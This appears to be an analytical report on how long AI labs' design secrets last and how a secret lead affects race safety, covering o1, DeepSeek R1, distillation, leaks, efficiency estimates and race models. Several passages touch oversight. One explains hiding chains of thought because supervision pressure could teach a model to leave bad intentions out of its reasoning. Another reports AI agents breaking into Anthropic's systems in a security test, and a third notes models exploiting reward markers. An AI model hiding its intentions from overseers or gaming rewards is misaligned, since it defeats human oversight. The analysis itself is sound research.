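Outsiders first heard of something similar in November 2023, when Reuters and The Information reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could apparently solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry. A Reuters source compared the work to STaR, a method that researchers at Stanford and Google had published in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems and is then trained on the attempts that reach the right answer.

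On the scale of disclosure used earlier, the first report was a claim of capability and the second was a hint at the kind of advance. No rival released a comparable model in the ten months between the first report and o1. The rumours may have been too vague to help. Many people guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, an old reinforcement learning method, with A*, an old algorithm for finding the shortest path through a graph. A team that believed this guess would have started by building a search algorithm.

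| Date | Event | Days from the announcement of o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | OpenAI obtains the first convincing RLSlow results | about 14 months before |
| November 2023 | Press reports on Q* | almost 10 months before |
| July 2024 | Reuters report on Strawberry | 2 months before |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
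| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba releases QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Moonshot AI releases Kimi k1.5 | 130 |

### What OpenAI said and hid about o1

The o1 announcement revealed more than the rumours had. OpenAI said, as quoted in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI o1* (2024), that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to think productively in its chain of thought, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. Competitors could learn from this which method to try, and that spending more on it would probably bring further gains. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) also reported that people strongly preferred o1-preview to the older GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics.

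Competitors could also read several sample chains of thought that OpenAI published in full, in which the model tried an approach, noticed a mistake and started again. A few weeks later, Noam Brown, one of the researchers, explained in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital that extra thinking helps most with problems such as Sudoku, where a correct answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Many problems in mathematics and programming share this property, and a developer can mark attempts at them automatically.

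OpenAI did not publish o1's training data, the model's size or how it rewarded good answers. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary. Developers still had to pay for the hidden tokens, which Willison found frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024).

OpenAI gave safety and commercial reasons for hiding the model's chain of thought. If the chain of thought accurately reflects what the model is doing, overseers can read it for signs of trouble, such as an intention to manipulate the user. To keep it accurate, OpenAI did not want to train the model to make it presentable, and it did not want to show customers a chain of thought without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage as factors.

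Two years later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hid the text mainly to protect it from what he calls supervision pressure. A company that displays its model's thoughts has a reason to penalise embarrassing ones, and the model may then learn to leave its bad intentions out of the text. He calls preventing distillation, or the training of another model on the first one's outputs, a secondary reason. Either reason would have led OpenAI to hide the text, so outsiders have only his word for which mattered more. Still, the safety reason is more specific than the one OpenAI gave for GPT-4, because it explains how disclosure could make a model harder to oversee. It is a reason to hide a model's thoughts from customers, but not its training method or architecture.

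### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the full model, R1, 130 days after o1-preview. It published R1's weights and a paper on its methods. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while OpenAI's December version of o1 scored 79.2%. R1 also powered the first consumer chatbot to show the full chain of thought, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025).

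The researchers began with an experimental version, R1-Zero. They took DeepSeek's existing V3 base model, gave it problems with answers that a program could check, and had it write a group of attempts at each. Their algorithm gave each attempt a score, or advantage, by comparing its reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. During training, R1-Zero's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought grew longer without anyone telling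 it how to reason.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples, then used reinforcement learning, then trained on a larger set of selected answers, and finally used reinforcement learning again.

DeepSeek also described two approaches that it had dropped:

- A process reward model, which marks each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was right. The model being trained could also learn to exploit the marker's mistakes.
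- Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the most promising. It helped DeepMind's AlphaGo to master the board game Go. But text offers vastly more possible continuations than a board game does, and DeepSeek struggled to train a model that could judge partial answers well enough to guide the search.

Both ideas were prominent in the published literature. OpenAI had promoted process rewards in a paper of May 2023 and released 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. A competitor that followed OpenAI's publications could have spent months on this method, which DeepSeek found unhelpful, so the o1 announcement was useful partly because it stressed reinforcement learning. But the announcement did not rule out the alternatives, so DeepSeek still had to test them, and it noted that its failures did not prove the methods could never work.

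Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek in January 2025 and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew what those ideas were and had no obvious commercial reason to give DeepSeek this credit. But his remark is only about how DeepSeek worked out its method, not whether o1 led it to put so much effort into the problem.

### Fourteen months against four

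OpenAI announced its model in September 2024, about 14 months after its first convincing result. DeepSeek matched it about four months later. The announcement would have saved DeepSeek ten months only if DeepSeek had started that September and would otherwise have worked at OpenAI's pace.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Cottier reports that Meta's OPT-175B project took 78 days, and Meta had a published method to follow. DeepSeek had a working preview of a new kind of model 69 days after the September announcement, which suggests that it had already started some of the work. It had published its training algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, when it used the algorithm to improve a model's mathematics. If DeepSeek had done most of the work by September, the announcement may have saved it only weeks.

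During its 14 months, OpenAI had to turn an early result into a product and find out for itself how far the method would go, so it was not simply keeping a finished model secret. DeepSeek also had a better starting point than OpenAI had in 2023. It released V3, the base for R1, only in late December 2024, so R1's release date may have depended as much on when V3 was ready as on anything OpenAI said.

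Moonshot AI provides more direct evidence that o1 changed a rival's priorities. After the release of Kimi k1.5, Moonshot researcher Flood Sung wrote that the company had seen the value of long chains of thought more than a year earlier but had given them low priority, largely because long outputs are slow and expensive to produce. Sung wrote that o1 made the company reconsider. In the terms of the search model, Moonshot already had the idea on its list but lacked proof that it was worth the cost. This is one researcher's recollection, but it shows the effect of a hint more clearly than a comparison of dates does.

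The ten months of rumours also affect how to interpret the 14 months of secrecy. If a hint were enough to start a successful search, the Q* reports might have led a competitor to build a rival model by the summer of 2024. Competitors may not have believed the reports, or they may have believed them and needed until the autumn to build one. The model that anyone could test in September 2024 was much better proof than an anonymous source, and it came with a public description of the method. R1 is therefore a case of copying after a product launch, and is weak evidence of what a researcher's vague remark in an interview would have done.

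### Other sources of a rival's progress

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can make a copied technique look like an independent rediscovery. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that a medium-sized Alibaba model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after the team applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and 72.6% when they trained it on R1's outputs instead. A developer with access to a better model's reasoning can therefore skip much of the learning and all of the research into how to produce that reasoning.

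OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said, when Nature published the R1 paper, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages used to train its base model included text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not easily have collected them in bulk, but it could have used o1's final answers. Anyone who could buy access to o1 could have done the same, whatever OpenAI had said about its method.

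The same dispute continues over newer models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*On Kimi K3*, 2026) thinks that distillation from Anthropic's Claude explains part of Kimi K3's performance but nowhere near all of it, and points out that the model is also very large. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Western companies have strengthened their defences against distillation, and suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result. But the United States was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips at the time, so a wider gap would not show which measure had worked.

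People also carry knowledge between companies. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began work on scaling up language models soon afterwards, months before the GPT-3 paper, and that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". The project therefore drew on Irving's experience, the team's own plans and OpenAI's publication, and it is unclear how much each affected its seven-month lag. Outsiders also have difficulty assessing the effect of an employee's move because what new colleagues share in meetings is not published.

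DeepSeek and Moonshot released their models on the same day, and both had got good results from reinforcement learning on long chains of thought without tree search or process rewards. This looks like parallel discovery, but both teams could equally have drawn on the same announcement in September and the same papers before it. Researchers had shown in 2022 that models do better when they write out their steps, and STaR had shown that a model could learn from its own successful reasoning. A hint has to supply less when more of the method is already published, which also makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the hint mattered.

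### The lag of open-weight models

Analysts often measure copying by how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind proprietary models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

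The measured lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. It will shrink only when a better open model comes out. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days behind when it was released, which is exactly the time since the release of o1-preview.

Other estimates vary with the task. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes four of them. Epoch AI's most recent figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which uses an index of cybersecurity tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also compares models' skill at attacking computer systems. *How far behind are open models?*, on the forum LessWrong,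 compares results on 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, on average | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
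| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |

The larger gap on private questions suggests that some open models do better on well-known tests than in general, perhaps because their developers train with those tests in mind. The true lag may therefore be longer than the headline figures. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed, so rivals appear to be copying faster in that field.

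All these figures are measured from the date a proprietary model went on sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came 130 days after o1-preview but about a year and a half after OpenAI's first internal results on reasoning. The longer interval is a better measure of how much time secrecy gave OpenAI, though it includes months in which OpenAI had only an early result.

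The length of a lag also depends on everything else that helps or hinders a rival, including chips, money, data, staff, distillation and the choice of release date. To measure how much a hint helped, we would have to know how long the rival would have taken without it. Of the studies described here, only Cottier's estimates this, and its range of one to 18 months shows how hard it is to estimate.

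Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in Raschka's comparison, was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon and Moonshot could read the same announcements, interviews and leaks, so public hints alone cannot explain the difference. They also can't easily explain why open models trail by about four months on Epoch AI's general index but by six or seven in cybersecurity. A three-month lag doesn't show whether hints saved a rival half a year or no time at all.

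## How long a design secret lasts and how much lead it gives

A laboratory can lose the lead from a secret design if a rival learns the design, through a leak or its own research, or matches the result with other improvements. How much a hint hurts the laboratory therefore depends on how long it could otherwise have kept the secret and how far ahead the design puts it.

### Rediscovery and departing staff

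Frontier laboratories work on similar problems with similar tools, so a rival can find the same idea without a leak, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses in cryptography. The time one laboratory spent on a discovery doesn't reliably predict how long others will need. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI worked on reasoning for years, and that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic then had the technique within a few months. OpenAI was already selling o1 by then, so his account doesn't show whether the others rediscovered the technique or copied it.

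Employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and the law does little to stop this. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had recruited its staff to obtain source code and other confidential information about the chatbot Grok (Konduparty, 2026). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

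The judge gave xAI three weeks to revise its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to investigate because the company should have looked into the facts before suing. In June she dismissed the revised complaint too, without letting xAI amend it again. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

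The rulings were based on what xAI had alleged about OpenAI's own conduct, so they leave open whether any secrets reached OpenAI. xAI also separately sued a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. A company can more easily accuse a person who copied files than a competitor that hired someone who remembers a design, and an idea for an architecture is easy to remember. Lawsuits are also slow. The second dismissal came nine months after xAI filed, while DeepSeek needed about four months to match o1, so even a successful suit may end after the secret has lost most of its value.

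### Break-ins, leaks and guesses from outside

In October 2026 the startup Cathedral showed how an outsider might reach a laboratory's internal conversations. Anthropic pays outside researchers who report flaws in its systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff spent a few days trying to break into those systems and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and workplace chat messages on Slack.

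Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and no source code or model weights. Anthropic had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off access the same day. There is no public evidence that the agents saw anything about model design. But a single chat message can reveal an architecture, though not the weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest hack of that week and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both do most of their work on Slack.

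Other break-ins reveal less about design. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Such users can observe a model's behavior and speed, but not its internal workings.

Employees can also talk to journalists, as apparently happened with GPT-4 in 2023 and again before The Information's 2026 report on Astra. A press leak reaches every competitor at once, whereas a departing employee informs only one. Press leaks are also less reliable, because readers cannot question the source.

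Outsiders can guess at a lab's advances even when nobody there discusses them. A sudden price cut may mean that a model has become cheaper to run, a change in speed may point to a different way of computing, and job advertisements may show where a company is investing. But each sign has several possible explanations. A company can cut prices because it has a better design, a smaller model or newer chips, or because it will accept a lower profit. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studies the cost of running models, therefore treats open-weight models separately. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition forces its price closer to its cost, which makes a falling price better evidence of technical progress.

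Several signs together can support a more specific guess, one that roughly matches what a researcher's hint would have revealed. For example, a 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

### Converting a gain into months

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one model has higher algorithmic efficiency than another if it reaches the same performance with less computing power, either in training or in use. A new design that needs a tenth of the computing power for the same result offers a tenfold gain in efficiency.

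Suppose Harrow, the invented laboratory, has a secret design with a gain of m. Its rivals don't know the design, but their other improvements halve the computing power they need for a given result every h months. After t months they need 2^(t/h) times less than before. They match Harrow's present result when 2^(t/h) = m, which gives

t = h × log₂(m) months.

A gain of 2 is therefore worth h months, and a gain of 4 is worth 2h. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that h was about eight months for training. With that figure, a gain of 1.4 is worth about four months (8 × 0.49), and a gain of 10 about 27 months (8 × 3.32).

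Harrow keeps its lead for the full 27 months only if the secret lasts that long. If a rival learns the design after six months and needs three more to train a model with it, the lead is nine months. With a gain of 1.4, the lead is only four months, because the rival's other improvements would close the gap before the design leaked. A hint that makes the design leak sooner can therefore shorten Harrow's lead by the same amount of time if the gain is large, but by a few months at most if it is small.

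The formula also holds the rival's computing power fixed, but training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A rival that keeps up with this growth adds 2.3 doublings a year to the 1.5 it gets from better algorithms, which makes one doubling about every 3.1 months. It would reach Harrow's present level after about a month and a half if the gain is 1.4, and after ten months if it is 10. Harrow can buy more chips too, which would raise its own level but would not delay the rival in reaching Harrow's present level.

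Harrow's rivals may also have secrets. If Harrow has private methods worth a factor of 10 and a rival has different ones worth a factor of 6, Harrow's net advantage is 10/6, or about 1.7. At h = 8, that is a lead of about six months.

### How fast the field improves

The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is close to the old one. It puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year on a natural logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 2.5 a year and a halving time of nine months. At that rate, a 1.4-fold gain is worth 4.4 months and a tenfold gain is worth 30. Tadepalli pools four estimates but relies mainly on the falling cost of running models, so the figure suits a design like Harrow's, which makes a model cheaper to use. The estimate ranges from 0.42 to 2.02 a year, so a tenfold gain could be worth between 14 months and five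 and a half years.

Recent estimates of gains in training efficiency are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and compared the scores with the computing power used in training. It found that the computation needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

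*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the fastest of these estimates. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with less training computation than any earlier model. The estimate may partly reflect distillation, but a rival trying to catch up can use distillation too.

| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Improvement per year | Halving time | Lead from a gain of 1.4 | Lead from a gain of 10 |
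|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training | 2.8 times | 8 months | 4 months | 27 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | Running a model | 3 times | 7.6 months | 4 months | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training | 6 times | 4.6 months | 2 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Training | 10 times | 3.6 months | 2 months | 12 months |
| MIRI | Training, for models catching up | 60 times | 2 months | 1 month | 7 months |
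| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mainly running a model | 2.5 times | 9 months | 4 months | 30 months |

The faster the field improves, the shorter the lead any one secret gives. A gain of 1.4 gives a lead of one to four months in every row, so the choice of estimate hardly matters. It matters more for a gain of 10, where the lead could be anywhere from half a year to two and a half years.

Secrecy is one reason for the disagreement. Companies often don't publish how much computing power they used, so analysts have few models to compare and must guess some of the figures. The Epoch AI article also accepts the criticism that the 2024 study treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. By one calculation, dropping that assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

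The gaps between real models offer a rough check. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models, which came from several companies, were all within about 0.2 points of one another. The best score was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the spread was about four months of progress. By their conversion, it was also equivalent to roughly a threefold difference in training computation. If one company had held a secret equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation, and its rivals could not offset it, its public models should have led by nearly 0.4 points. But the company may have kept its best design for unreleased models.

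### A few large gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They found a more uneven pattern than the steady series of improvements, each worth a little time, that an average rate of progress suggests.

Researchers trained small language models and changed one component at a time, such as the way a model keeps track of word order. Most changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. All the improvements they tested, including the move to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. The lead from several secrets can therefore be shorter than the sum of their separate leads. If efficiency doubles every 8 months (h = 8), the separate gains would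 suggest a total lead of 36 months, while the combined gain is worth only 24.

The researchers then compared architectures at several sizes. The transformer largely replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas the smaller changes made since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size.

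When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing power of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the right scale for the lead-time formula.

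The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the Epoch AI article points out that the trend lines are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of computing power. The experiments also leave out most gains from better data and the later stages of training, and Epoch AI thinks those gains are large. Its article compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be a million times more efficient, but the designs don't look different enough to explain that.

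If better data explains much of the difference, a hint about architecture gives away only part of a laboratory's lead. And if most changes to an architecture produce less than a twofold gain, most architectural secrets give a lead of less than eight months, even at the slower rate of 2024. The case for secrecy is strongest for the rare design with a very large gain. The study found two large gains, but it covers only published methods, so it can't show how often laboratories have kept such a design secret.

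### Secrets that need a large computer

When the gain from a design grows with scale, the secret is worth more to rivals with more computing power. Epoch AI interprets the comparison between transformers and LSTMs as showing a 6.3-fold gain at one level of computing power and a 26-fold gain at 30 times that level. A small developer that stole the transformer in 2016 would have gained much less from it than Google did.

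Such designs are also harder to test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if a method gives the same gain at every size, one experiment is enough to measure it, but if the gain varies, a developer has to test the method at many sizes. A rival that tries Harrow's design on a small model may see a disappointing improvement and drop it. A hint that the design works better at large scale could prevent that mistake, but only a rival with enough chips could act on it. In the earlier search model, hints help poorer rivals most if they can afford the tests, but they often can't afford to test these designs.

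Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that he sees new algorithms "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling", and that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing power. If he is right, a design secret is worth little to a rival without many chips. The secret is also unlikely to last long among companies with many chips, since they are also scaling and will make the same discoveries.

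The transformer only partly fits Pachocki's view. Its full value appeared at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, but its inventors needed only a single machine to train the standard version. A team with modest resources could have discovered it, and a rich company's advantage lay in what it could do with the idea afterwards. The correlation he describes also has another possible explanation, since companies with the most chips tend to hire the most researchers. His argument therefore gives more reason not to worry about small developers copying a design than to expect every large developer to find it soon.

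### AI agents as searchers

A rival can use AI models as well as its own staff to search for a secret design. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, a skill it calls experimental research taste. The test had eight open-ended problems in AI research, including how to select training data and how to defend a model against hostile prompts. Models and human experts worked under the same conditions. Each proposed an experiment, a separate AI agent coded and ran it, and the model or expert read the results and proposed the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

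The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match the best human attempt at the same problem. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for a human expert. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

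In the earlier example, Harrow's rival needed 10.5 months on average to search its 20 ideas, or 2.5 months after a hint. If an agent made the rival 2.3 times as efficient, the search would take about 4.6 months without the hint and 1.1 months with it. The hint would then save 3.5 months instead of 8. Better agents would therefore reduce both how long the secret lasts and how much Harrow gains by not hinting at it.

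Agents might not have to run every test. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments based on earlier attempts. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that each score would match the previous one and the best accuracy that random variation allows. A rival could use such predictions to test its most promising ideas first.

These figures probably overstate how much real searches will speed up. The test problems came with a quick and reliable score, and none needed more than one chip. A laboratory often has to choose its own measure of success, and if a design's gain depends on scale, the gain may appear only in an expensive training run. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the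 effect. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Progress measured by final score alone, ignoring computing time, did not accelerate and doubled only about every 15 months.

The models also stayed close to the published literature. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final solutions. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined published methods, and some changed a published method substantially. None contained an important component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts' solutions had no such component either. About 72% combined published methods, 20% followed existing recipes and 8% changed a published method substantially. The small problems and short time limit may therefore explain the lack of inventions just as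 well as a weakness of AI would.

Agents are thus most likely to uncover secrets that combine published ideas in a new way. OpenAI probably could not keep a mixture-of-experts design secret for long if its rivals' agents could read the same papers and try the obvious variants. A hint about a truly new component might be more valuable than before, because it could supply the idea, which the agents in this study did not produce, and leave them to do the rest.

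The leader has agents too. If agents double the pace of algorithmic progress at every laboratory, the halving time falls from eight months to four, and a tenfold gain gives a lead of 13 months instead of 27. A laboratory whose private agents are much better than the ones its rivals can buy might instead find new secrets faster than it loses old ones. According to an OpenAI blog post cited by Fortune (2026), in mid-August 2026 experiments per researcher reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But people still chose the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work they gave to agents.

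## Whether a secret lead makes development safer

A lead of a few months protects people only if close competition makes laboratories take risks and the leader uses the extra time to reduce them. Researchers have studied the first condition with mathematical models of races. The second depends on what laboratories do in private, which outsiders can rarely see.

### A race between two laboratories

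*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

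A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. Each team chooses the safety level that maximizes its expected payoff, given what the others choose.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows every team's. Suppose Harrow, the invented laboratory, has one rival, with e = 1 and μ = 2.

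If neither laboratory knows its capability, both take full precautions. If Harrow lowered its safety to 0.9, it would win about 55% of the time instead of 50%. But a tenth of those wins would end in disaster, so its chance of success would fall to about 49%.

If each laboratory knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. Harrow, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety level of 0.75, while a laboratory with a capability of 0.4 chooses only 0.2. The weaker laboratory will probably lose, so it has little to fear from a disaster that can happen only if it wins.

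If Harrow and its rival each know both capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between them. Suppose Harrow's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.4. The rival gains nothing from Harrow's success, so it will give up all its precautions, which brings its score to 1.4. Harrow can keep up only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster, compared with 25% when each knew only its own capability. But if the rival's capability is 0.4, Harrow can take full precautions and still win, so the risk falls from 25% to zero.

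The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two laboratories, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five laboratories, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the chosen inputs and are not forecasts. What the laboratories learn about each other is harmful on average in the first row but helpful in the second, because a laboratory that would benefit somewhat from its rival's success has less reason to abandon its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the first condition, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Frontier laboratories now have a fair idea of their own abilities,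 so it is more realistic to compare the second and third conditions.

### Knowing about a lead and having one

A rival can learn from a hint how far ahead Harrow is, and can also use it to catch up. The model's three conditions concern only knowledge, but the size of the lead also affects safety. With e = 1 and full knowledge, Harrow's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a remark that cut the lead from 0.8 to 0.3 would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 70%.

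This strongly supports secrecy only if the leader uses its lead to make development safer, which is the third premise of the argument for withholding. The premise holds in the model because a team gains nothing by winning by a larger margin, so it puts its whole surplus into precautions. A real company can instead use the surplus to win customers or to start training a bigger model.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a commercial version of the race, in which a company announces a breakthrough and its rivals rush out their own models, often cutting planned safety tests short. That is plausible, but the pressure comes from the new product, because customers who prefer Harrow's model will switch to it whether or not Harrow's chief scientist mentions the architecture.

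Secrecy on all sides also makes a lead harder to use, because a laboratory that doesn't know how far ahead it is cannot safely slow down. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues' calculations made this look very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

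Better information might not have been enough, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war. Its leaders had less reason to hurry by then, but they still didn't use the time to be more careful.

### How much a small lead decides

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If Harrow's score exceeds its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

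1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.1 gives Harrow a 52% chance at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50.

When m is low, a laboratory gains little by cutting its precautions, even if it knows that a rival is close. Public knowledge then does more good than harm, because weak competitors can see that they are far behind and have less reason to take risks. In the main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

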